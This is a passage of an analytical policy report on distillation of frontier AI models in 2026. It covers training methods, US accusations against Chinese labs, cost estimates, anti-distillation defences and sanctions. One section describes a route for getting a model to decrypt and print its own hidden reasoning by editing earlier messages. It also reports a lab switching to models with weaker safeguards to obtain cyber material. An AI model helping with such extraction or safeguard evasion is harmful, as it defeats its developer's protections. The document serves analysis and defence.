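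The paper's findings still hold, but its title is out of date because the best open base models are now much stronger. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 200 times as many as the largest student model in the study. A developer with such a model already has most of the knowledge and can use a rival model's answers just to teach it particular skills, which already worked in 2023.

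### Reasoning and tool-use records

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. A student model can learn more from this trace than from the answer alone, because the trace shows how the teacher model splits up a problem, checks a step and abandons an approach that fails.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known use of traces. DeepSeek collected 800,000 samples, most of them generated by its own reasoning model, and trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on them for two or three passes. DeepSeek also tried training smaller models directly with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reported that the distilled models performed better. A likely reason is that a small model seldom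 solves hard problems on its own, so RL gives it few successes to learn from, whereas each trace gives it a worked solution.

But DeepSeek produced its teacher with large-scale RL on a much bigger model. An earlier version, R1-Zero, learned to check and reconsider its own work through RL alone, with no worked examples first. Once DeepSeek had an ability, distillation spread it cheaply to smaller models. DeepSeek had the teacher's full reasoning traces because it owned the teacher, whereas customers of closed models often see only a summary of the reasoning.

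*The Distillation Game* (2026) measures what a distiller can get from current closed models by training Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on material from three commercial teacher models and testing it on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems).

| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
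| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The traces helped a great deal on GSM8K, the easy test, but on the hard test they added only 1 to 5 points over plain answers. The untrained student scored below 1 percent on GSM8K's school arithmetic, which suggests that it was not really attempting the problems. Part of its gain there may come from learning to write out any working at all, which many teachers could have taught it. The student still learned something from summaries of the reasoning, though less than from full traces.

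A distiller can also get more out of the same teacher by selecting which of its answers to train the student on. The teacher's best solution may be too different from what the student would generate for the student to learn well from it. In *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026), the distiller collects several solutions to each problem through an API and keeps the one most predictable to the student. This raised scores by an average of 4 points over ordinary distillation, even though the distiller could not control how the teacher generated its text.

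Records of tool use extend distillation to long tasks. They show which commands a model ran, what came back and what it did next, so they can teach a student model to repair a program or search a database. But they cover only situations the teacher encountered. A student makes different mistakes, and after a few of them it may be in a situation that no record covers. It therefore has to learn from its own attempts, with feedback on which were good.

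### Using the teacher as a grader

A closed model can act as the teacher by scoring a student model's answers against a list of criteria, with the scores used as rewards in RL. The student learns from its own attempts, including solutions the teacher would not have produced. This is particularly useful for work that ordinary software can't grade, such as a legal memo. But the distiller must supply the computing power for every attempt, and the student must sometimes succeed, or there is nothing to reward.

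*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lets a student model consult a stronger model while it works on a long task. Training then scores the student's own attempts using the experience it gained with that help. The student reached 59.8 on the final test, which it took without help. It reached 55.4 when it imitated the consulted responses, 52.1 when it learned only from its own unaided successes, and 47.5 with consultation and ordinary RL but no distillation step.

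The gains also carried over to other tests. A student with 4 billion parameters gained 4.9 points on Terminal-Bench and 5.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, while one with 9 billion gained 9.9 and 4.4. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues had found improvement only on tasks that their training data covered well. Citing its own research, Anthropic now makes the much stronger claim that distilling a frontier model's reasoning can improve a student in biology or hacking even when the harvested exchanges contain little about either, but it gives no scores. The newer experiment's gains of a few points on coding tests make some spread of skills plausible, but they don't show that it extends to dangerous biology.

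Matching scores can also hide differences between student and teacher. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) notes that two models with the same benchmark result may fail on different inputs, use tools differently or differ in how well they recognise their own uncertainty. If distillers concentrate on the skills that popular tests measure, their models should look closest to the frontier on those tests and weaker elsewhere. Open models do show a longer lag on private tests than on public ones, but leaked test questions would also produce that pattern.

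The methods need different things from the distiller:

| Method | What the distiller needs from the teacher | What the student mainly gains | What the distiller must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Probabilities of possible next tokens | How the teacher ranks the alternatives | A way to match the two vocabularies |
| Imitating answers | Text | Style, format and narrow skills | A base model that already has the knowledge |
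| Imitating traces | Reasoning or tool-use records | Ways of working through a problem | A base model able to follow the steps |
| Grading | Scores for the student's attempts | Judgement about what is good | RL, and computing power for many attempts |

### What American companies and agencies allege

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Google has described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, Lawfare reports. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures.

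In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it prohibits customers from using its outputs to train competing models without permission. DeepSeek accounted for the fewest exchanges, but it allegedly used Claude to write out reasoning and to grade answers for reinforcement learning. Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

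In September, Anthropic described further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, three of which it had already named in February. The counts were much larger.

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
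| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – |
| SenseTime | – | No count | – |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, but not all of them were training examples. Anthropic says that most of Z.ai's exchanges went into cleaning up material it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude as an ordinary engineering assistant to help build its training systems. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek used Claude to answer some of their own customers without telling them, and saved exchanges for training. SenseTime allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that such purchases are hard to stop because the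 original users may have been legitimate customers.

On 8 September, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the advisory as saying that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

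Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's campaign fed the training of its V3 and R1 models, and that its targets included GPT-5. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025), so it could have contributed only to later updates, not to the versions that made DeepSeek famous.

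The agencies also say that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, so Moonshot had about six weeks at most to use the data. That is enough time to add it to the last stages of training, but not to base the whole model on it. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot describes a ten-day sample of almost 300,000 relayed requests, the vast majority of which went to Anthropic's Opus models.

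It is hard to tell how independent these accusations are of one another. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns by matching network addresses, account data and other technical traces, and that other companies confirmed some of the findings. Outsiders can't check the attributions or the counts because the underlying records are private. The advisory repeats a detail Anthropic had published months earlier, that MiniMax switched to a new model within 24 hours, so the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own reports. SecureWorld notes that the agencies inferred the Chinese government's awareness and presented no direct evidence of state direction.

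Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it sells closed models and supports limits on chip exports to China, but that is no reason to dismiss its figures. Three American companies have described similar behaviour, and Anthropic's account is specific enough that a false version would be risky to publish. Large-scale collection probably happened, but the accusers haven't shown how much any of the resulting models improved.

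### China's reply and the documents Reuters found

The Chinese government denies the charge and defends the technique. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (27 July 2026), China's Ministry of Commerce said that the American claims lacked "any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. After the September advisory, China again called the claims "unfounded accusations", according to Financial Express.

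The complaint about a double standard has some support. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Caixin (2026) reports that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others signed a letter in July asking policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised data collection. But using Moonshot's weights is different from opening thousands of false accounts with a company that refuses to serve you, because Moonshot publishes its weights for others to use.

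The ministry also argues that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. This would be a good argument if collecting data took many months. But at the peak rate Anthropic reports for Alibaba, nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a distiller would need less than seven hours to collect as many samples as DeepSeek used for its smaller models. Training and testing take longer, but one would expect a short gap whether a developer distilled quickly or worked independently.

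The best independent evidence comes from Chinese researchers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and The Straits Times published the findings in November as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write and refine material for smaller Qwen models. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to produce plans for coordinating several AI agents.

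These documents show that training on American outputs is common in China, and they don't depend on an accuser's private records. They are much weaker evidence about the 2026 allegations, because the researchers published what they did, and the projects Reuters describes are small and none is a flagship model such as Kimi K3. The policy documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they don't call for distilling American models. According to an American official, Chinese regulators defended the technique in private talks in July but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft.

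### What the answers cost

If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February account contained 5,000 tokens of output, and the distiller paid $15 per million tokens, the 80 billion tokens would cost about $1.2 million. On the same assumptions, the 190 million exchanges in the September report would cost about $14 million, and 800,000 samples, the number DeepSeek used for its smaller models, would cost $60,000.

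The real figures could be several times higher or lower. Coding sessions can be far longer than 5,000 tokens, and customers also pay for input text. But the advisory describes resellers that charge a fraction of the official price, and Anthropic reports that some accounts were paid for with stolen cards.

Still, collecting the answers costs little compared with building a frontier model. DeepSeek gave a training cost of $5.6 million for V3, which the agencies call misleading because it leaves out data obtained by distillation. If they mean the price of the answers, the omission is probably small. At the assumed price and length, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would have cost about $11,000. The agencies have a stronger point if they mean what OpenAI and Anthropic spent on developing the models that produced the answers, because a distiller doesn't have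 to repeat that research, including the failed experiments.

Price also does little to limit who can distil, because a mid-sized company could afford it if it had a base model worth improving.

### How much of the catching up distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Will Cong, an academic in Singapore quoted by Financial Express, called the American account a "contested claim" that should not be the only explanation.

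No public experiment establishes how much training on a closed rival's outputs helps a leading open model approach the frontier. A direct test would train the same base model with and without those outputs and compare both results with the frontier. The published experiments use far smaller student models, and the developers of the leading open models have no reason to publish such a comparison. The number of exchanges with the closed model can't replace this test because it measures effort rather than improvement.

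The timing of the alleged distillation campaigns also does little to show whether distillation helped open models catch up. The agencies date the campaigns from late 2024, and measures of the lag between open and closed models differ on whether it has shrunk since then. By Raschka's count, Llama 3.1 405B had already come within about two and a half months of the closed frontier before the alleged campaigns began.

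A comparison between countries is more suggestive. American developers have better access to chips, yet in early December 2026 their best open-weight model was about twice as far behind the frontier as the best Chinese one. This could be because distillation helps Chinese developers more. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs for training competitors, and an American company that ignored those terms would be easier to sue than a Chinese one. But the gap could also exist simply because the strongest American developers keep their best models closed, while several of China's strongest publish theirs.

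Distillation can't explain the base models' capabilities. A rival's answers make up a tiny share of the text that a model with trillions of parameters learns from, and the 2023 experiments showed that imitation does little for a student model that lacks the underlying knowledge. Developers still need chips to train the base model, do RL and run the finished model. Anthropic argues that distilling at scale also requires advanced chips, which is part of its case for export controls.

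Chinese developers also have skills of their own. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL directly from a base model and published the method, so other developers could use it without querying anyone's API. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every closed model in IT之家's table on a test of office workflows. A student that only imitated its teachers would be unlikely to beat all of them, though one that combined the best answers of several might. Moonshot probably did a good deal of its own RL on office tasks.

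The case that distillation has a large effect is strongest for training done after the base model is finished. GLM-5.3 is the clearest example because its base model did not change and, if Anthropic is right, Z.ai was collecting a stronger model's solutions before the release. But Z.ai could also have improved GLM-5.3 with RL on problems that a computer can check, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the stronger model.

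Most plausibly, distillation saves open developers months on particular skills, mainly coding, tool use and reasoning, but whether they can compete at all depends on their own base models, engineers and chips. The public evidence doesn't show that distillation is the core of their strategy. It doesn't support calling it a minor convenience either, because companies would hardly run campaigns this large, at some legal risk, for something they could easily do without.

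If the doubling time is four months and distillation cuts open developers' lag from five months to four, the premium formula implies that the premium falls from 58 to 50 percent of the value of frontier access. Nobody knows how many months distillation saves, but even one could decide whether a state joins the club if its obligations are slightly above half the value of access.

The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs made elsewhere. If the leading companies stopped releasing better models, a distiller would soon run out of new skills to copy and would have to find further improvements itself.

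Restricting a model keeps rivals from training on its answers, but they can still train on the answers of other models. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. It also says that Z.ai gave up on Fable 5 because the safeguards degraded the cyber material it wanted, and moved to models with weaker protection, including Claude Opus 4.6. By the end of August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had nevertheless come close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. If Anthropic's account is complete, Z.ai reached that level through its own training and the answers of models already on general sale. A club that restricts only its best model may therefore lose much of its lead, because rivals can learn from the second-best models that its companies sell to everyone.

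## What could lengthen or shorten the lag

American companies could lengthen the lag by making their publicly available models harder to distil. The lag also depends on whether governments punish distillation, how much computing power open developers can get, and whether those developers keep publishing their weights. Company defences have probably lengthened the lag somewhat, but much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own measurements. A decision by China's leading developers to stop publishing weights could matter more, though most still publish them.

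### Hiding a model's reasoning

Developers often hide a model's reasoning or show customers only a summary. This makes distillation less effective but doesn't stop it, because a student model can still learn something from summaries. It also makes the model less useful to honest users, because a programmer who can't see why it made a mistake has a harder time correcting it.

Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning to API customers in encrypted form. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains how users could get around the encryption. The customer's software resends the whole conversation with every new message, including the encrypted reasoning, so that Claude has the full context. Because Claude can read the encrypted reasoning, a distiller could edit the messages that came before the reasoning to get Claude to decrypt and print it.

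For Anthropic's newest models, the API now checks that reasoning is sent back with the same messages, instructions and tools that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error or, if the customer prefers, removes the reasoning and continues. The check covers every API account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on four other models, including Opus 5.5, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026. On several models, Anthropic also ties each piece of reasoning to the account that produced it, so a distiller can't move saved conversations to a new account after a ban. Older models with weaker protections can no longer read newer models' reasoning, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*.

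Many legitimate programs edit earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation or add a tool partway through, and developers may have to rewrite these programs. Developers who instead let the API remove the reasoning may pay for many more tokens.

The check does not stop distillers whose accounts were opened before 31 August from editing conversations with Opus 5.5. It also does not cover Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models Z.ai allegedly turned to when Fable 5's safeguards hindered it.

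### Finding the distillers

Anthropic also screens requests with two classifiers trained to recognise attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports Anthropic's claim that the system is about as robust as the one that keeps Claude from helping to build biological weapons, and that it wrongly flags less than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests. A business that sends a million legitimate requests a month could therefore have up to 1,000 blocked. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests. This makes repeated attempts more expensive for distillers, but as Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out, honest customers may also pay for requests that Claude never answered.

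A single request from a distiller can look ordinary, so Anthropic searches for patterns across accounts, such as similar wording, shared payment methods and an unusual pace. In October, it said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of a campaign's start. In July, Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security policy, had said it was closing "on the order of millions of accounts per week" (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The October figure may cover only confirmed campaigns and the July one all suspicious accounts, but Anthropic's public statements don't make clear whether this explains the difference.

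Bans do little if a distiller can open a new account the next day. Identity checks, such as asking for company documents or a verified payment card, make each replacement more expensive. They also take honest customers' time and require them to give up some privacy, and a small firm without the right documents may lose access altogether. Resellers weaken the checks because the developer may know only the reseller and not who is buying access through it. In February, Anthropic identified resellers and proxy services as a way to get access to Claude.

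Developers can help one another detect distillation attacks by sharing what they find. If Anthropic bans a network of accounts, OpenAI and Google can search their own records for the same payment details or network addresses. The developers first need to agree on what counts as an attack. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. Sharing could also cause a customer whom one company flags by mistake to lose access to several. But without sharing, Anthropic expects distillers to move to less protected services, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

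A developer can also mark its model's output. When several words would do equally well, the model can favour some of them in a secret pattern that readers won't notice. A student model trained on enough marked text may pick up the same pattern, and the developer can test for it. This could help to identify the copier, though it doesn't prevent copying, and it would have little effect on honest users if the answers stay as good. A distiller can weaken the mark by having another model rewrite the text.

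US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, according to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026). He may have meant deliberate marks, or looser signs such as a Chinese model identifying itself as Claude. The latter would be weaker evidence of deliberate copying, because Claude's answers are widespread online and any developer may collect them by accident.

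A developer can also give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. A hidden defence is harder to probe, but an honest user who triggers it can't tell why the model is performing badly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with some safeguards that users couldn't see, and faced a backlash (Fortune, 2026). The company apologised and called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It said hidden safeguards had let it release the model sooner, because visible ones have to withstand probing and take longer to build.

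### Why purchased logs remain a gap

Suppose a programmer pays for Claude, uses it to repair some software, and later sells the record of the session. The account is genuine and the requests are ordinary, so Anthropic has nothing suspicious to detect. *License to Distill*, from the investment firm Variant, describes this route and a second that could yield much more, in which a company runs a router, a service that passes customers' requests on to AI models, and saves everything that goes through it. Fedasiuk argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's outputs into training data.

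Anthropic's account check reduces the value of a purchased log, because the buyer can't use another account to make Claude reveal the encrypted reasoning in it. But the log still contains the requests, the answers, the commands Claude ran and their output, which is most of what a student model needs to learn tool use. Anthropic could forbid customers from selling logs, but it would have to discover each sale, and many businesses have good reasons to keep records of their own work.

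### Whether the defences have slowed anyone

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimates that the new measures have reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. KultureGeek notes that nobody independent has audited the estimate. It covers reasoning tokens taken from Anthropic's own platform, so it leaves out purchased logs and anything distillers now collect from other companies. Anthropic admits that it doesn't know how long the defences will hold.

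Even a 99 percent cut could leave distillers with a useful amount of data. One percent of the 190 million exchanges in Anthropic's September report is 1.9 million, more than twice the number of samples DeepSeek used to train its smaller reasoning models. The comparison is rough because many of those exchanges were not training examples and the cut applies to reasoning tokens, not exchanges.

The defences also cost Anthropic revenue. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. At the $15 per million tokens assumed earlier, each trillion would have brought in $15 million. A frontier developer can afford to lose that, so the cost of the defences alone probably won't make Anthropic drop them.

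A delay at Z.ai is the most direct sign that efforts to block distillation are having an effect. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a flagship model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed that date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed source who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes American companies clamping down on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on.

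One unnamed source is weak evidence, and large training projects can be delayed for many reasons. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects anti-distillation efforts to hurt intermediate releases in the near term, because such releases depend most on training after the base model is finished. Yet Z.ai released an intermediate model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, when it had not released its flagship, GLM-5.5. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5.

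Chhabra has made the largest claim about how much distillation shortens the lag. In July, he put the American lead over Chinese developers at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 without distillation. With a four-month doubling time, the shorter lag gives a premium of 65 to 79 percent and the longer one gives 88 to 96 percent. If he is right, stopping distillation would be worth a great deal to a club. But Chhabra works for a company that wants tighter controls, and he did not explain how he got the longer figure.

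Other writers expect stopping distillation to have less effect. Fedasiuk favours sanctions on fraudulent distillers, but thinks that stopping them would slow Chinese progress without halting it. He attributes DeepSeek R1's efficiency mainly to a change in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot denies that distillation produced Kimi K3's gains and attributes them to changes in the model's architecture. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that distillation can help a laboratory catch up much faster, but that most distillation is routine data processing that many companies' models could do.

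The defences therefore probably lengthen the lag, and Chhabra's figures are best treated as an upper limit on the increase. Any effect will also be gradual, because distillers keep the data they have already collected. An open model released in early 2027 could still benefit from answers its developer gathered in summer 2026.

### Sanctions and bills

On 21 July, shortly after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese labs found to have built their models on "theft". The next day, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while evading detection. China's Ministry of Commerce warned that it would take all necessary measures to protect its interests, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

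One possible penalty is being put on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy controlled American technology. Officials generally start by presuming they will refuse the licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Losing legal access to chips would hurt a Chinese AI developer more than losing access to Claude, which Anthropic already refuses to sell in China.

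The government had considered such listings before Bessent's threat. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved them but the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou found that no listing over distillation had followed by mid-October.

On 23 November, the Commerce Department blacklisted Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions, along with six other Southeast Asian entities. It gave the risk that they would divert advanced chips as its reason, not distillation, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted restricted chips and plans to contest the listing. It has some reason for optimism, since a US judge blocked certain Pentagon restrictions on the company in October.

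H.R. 8283, a bill before Congress, would direct the Secretary of State to assess which organisations had extracted American models' capabilities without permission (Hansen 2026, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*). A committee of officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List. Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November. The government can already list companies, so the main change would be that officials had to consider distillation cases and vote on them.

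The AI Cyber Defense Act is milder and would not punish anyone. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days to start working with companies on a definition of distillation attacks and on voluntary standards for detecting them, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern*. If it passed, it could make information sharing easier.

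Companies might also sue, though trade-secret law fits distillation poorly. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary on the website of the legal research group LawAI, Sokhansanj (2026) notes that a trade secret must be something its owner tries to keep secret, while anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers. He adds that the case would be different if distillers could obtain hidden material such as full reasoning chains. Anthropic has since described how a user could make Claude print its encrypted reasoning, and OpenAI says it stopped a similar effort and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. If the companies can prove such extraction in court, their case would be stronger than the one Sokhansanj considered in July.

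Legal penalties would most likely lengthen the lag, mainly by making chips harder to get. So far there is no evidence that the threat of penalties alone has changed how any Chinese developer trains its models.

### Rivals' computing power

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using restricted American chips through data centres in other countries. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives such a company more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Some operators that already serve these companies must obtain permission by 17 February 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the interval between the company's major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all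 its overseas computing power. If Moonshot were the only leading open developer, a one-year interval would add three months to the average lag, even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term but thinks a shift to Chinese chips could make the industry less vulnerable later. The rule is too new to show results, but it seems more likely than any distillation bill to lengthen the lag in 2027.

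### Why developers publish weights, and why they stop

Open models can match a closed one only if someone pays to train a strong model and then gives it away. For a developer that few foreign customers know or trust, publishing a model's weights is a quick way to win users, because they can run the model without sending the developer their data. Programmers then build tools around the model, and some customers later pay for a hosted version. Fedasiuk cites an estimate that Chinese models, many of them open, now handle most of the world's AI workloads. Even if that estimate is too high, publishing has brought Chinese developers customers in places where they would otherwise have struggled to compete with OpenAI.

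Companies that sell hardware have another motive to support open models. Nvidia earns money when anyone runs a large model on its chips, whoever trained it. Zhou reports that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, and in October was discussing closer involvement. Amazon's open-weight Ergo model could similarly attract customers for the computing power it rents out. Chinese chipmakers may benefit as well, since Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems that use its processors.

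Governments also have reasons to encourage the publication of model weights. China's commerce ministry says the country's AI companies promote technological self-reliance and international cooperation, and free models serve both aims. In Washington, the popularity of Chinese models has become an argument for supporting American alternatives.

Revenue is the clearest reason for a developer to stop publishing its weights. Once the weights are public, any hosting company can sell access to the model without paying to train it. Competition is already driving prices down. In October, DeepSeek and MiniMax both cut prices, with MiniMax claiming a 70 percent reduction in cost, according to the payments news site PYMNTS. Alibaba publishes smaller Qwen models but has kept flagships such as Qwen4-Max closed, so customers who want its best model have to pay Alibaba.

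Rising training costs make it harder to justify giving a model away. The Business Times describes low development costs as a key advantage of Chinese AI companies, one that distillation defences and chip restrictions now threaten. These measures slow a developer down, and they could also push it to close its next model, which would lengthen the lag further.

Safety concerns can delay or prevent the release of a model's weights. Z.ai held back the GLM-5.3 weights for two weeks, and Moonshot also announced Kimi K3.1 Pro before it published the weights. A delay adds to the lag for anyone who needs the weights. Two weeks would lengthen a four-month lag to about four and a half months and raise the premium from 50 to 54 percent. This change is small, but as open models become more capable, developers may need longer to test them or may decide that some are too dangerous to publish.

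One company's decision to close its models does little to lengthen the lag if others of similar strength keep publishing. In late September, Xiaomi's best open model and Moonshot's Kimi K3 were only about 2 points apart on the Intelligence Index, so the lag would hardly have changed if Xiaomi had stopped publishing. The lag would grow much longer only if all the leading Chinese developers stopped at around the same time, perhaps because the Chinese government told them to or because they all ran short of money.

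Even then, states can fall back on American and European open models, though these may be further behind the frontier. Reflection released its first open model, Beam, in early October with more than 40 partners, including Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion at a time, which makes it cheaper to run. Nvidia also released open models that companies can run on their own servers. The French developer Mistral published Mistral Large 4 in the same week that Moonshot released the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights, PYMNTS reported. None of these models shortens the lag until it beats the best Chinese model.

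### Washington's choice not to ban open models

The US government could ban Chinese open models at home to reduce their use, but it has chosen not to. Fedasiuk says officials support open-source software but want to punish covert, large-scale extraction. Zhou reports that David Sacks, an influential AI adviser to President Trump, sees companies' technical defences as a reason for the government to hold back.

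Businesses have lobbied for this outcome. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others defended ordinary distillation in the July letter, and China's commerce ministry says nearly 200 American startups urged Washington not to cut off Chinese open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price. Many of these companies have a financial stake in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and the startups save money by using them.

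Their opponents in Washington want to restrict Chinese models or keep them out of American infrastructure. Fedasiuk says they cite security risks and the theft of intellectual property. Anthropic adds that a distilled model may have the teacher's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. This objection is stronger against published weights than against a closed service, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy.

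Two proposals would give the critics part of what they want. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese AI models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would have the Department of Defense ban ten Chinese companies' models and other models substantially derived from those, including by distillation. Neither proposal was law by mid-October. The Senate provision could also cover American products if the department decided that Thinking Machines' reported use of a Moonshot model made Inkling "substantially derived" from it.

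Even a complete American ban on Chinese open-weight models would add little to a club's leverage abroad, because a ministry in Jakarta or Nairobi could still download them. The ban would affect the lag only indirectly, by taking customers from Chinese developers and leaving them less money for the next model.

The November chip rule also removed a US export control on the weights of advanced AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The change had little immediate effect, because the US government had never enforced the set of rules that contained the control.

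### Buying access from a closed supplier

If Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights but still sold access to their models, counting only open-weight models would overstate how much a state's outside option had shrunk. Suppose frontier access is worth 100 units a month and the doubling time is four months. At the lags measured on 3 December, the best Chinese open model would be worth 59 units to a state, and the best American one 36. Suppose also that the state values API access to a Chinese model at 80 percent of what the weights would be worth, because the supplier can see the state's questions and cut off its access. The next table shows the state's choices.

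| Chinese developers' policy | Best open weights | Chinese model through an API | Outside option | Club's premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish weights and sell access | 59 | 47 | 59 | 41 |
| Close the weights but sell access | 36 | 47 | 47 | 53 |
| Close the weights and stop selling abroad | 36 | None | 36 | 64 |

If Chinese developers closed their models but still sold API access, the premium would rise from 41 to 53 units. An estimate based only on open weights would put it at 64, about twice the increase. The result depends on how much the state trusts the supplier. If it valued the Chinese API less than about 60 percent as much as the weights, it would download the American model instead, and the premium would reach 64. If it didn't care about control or privacy, the premium would stay at 41.

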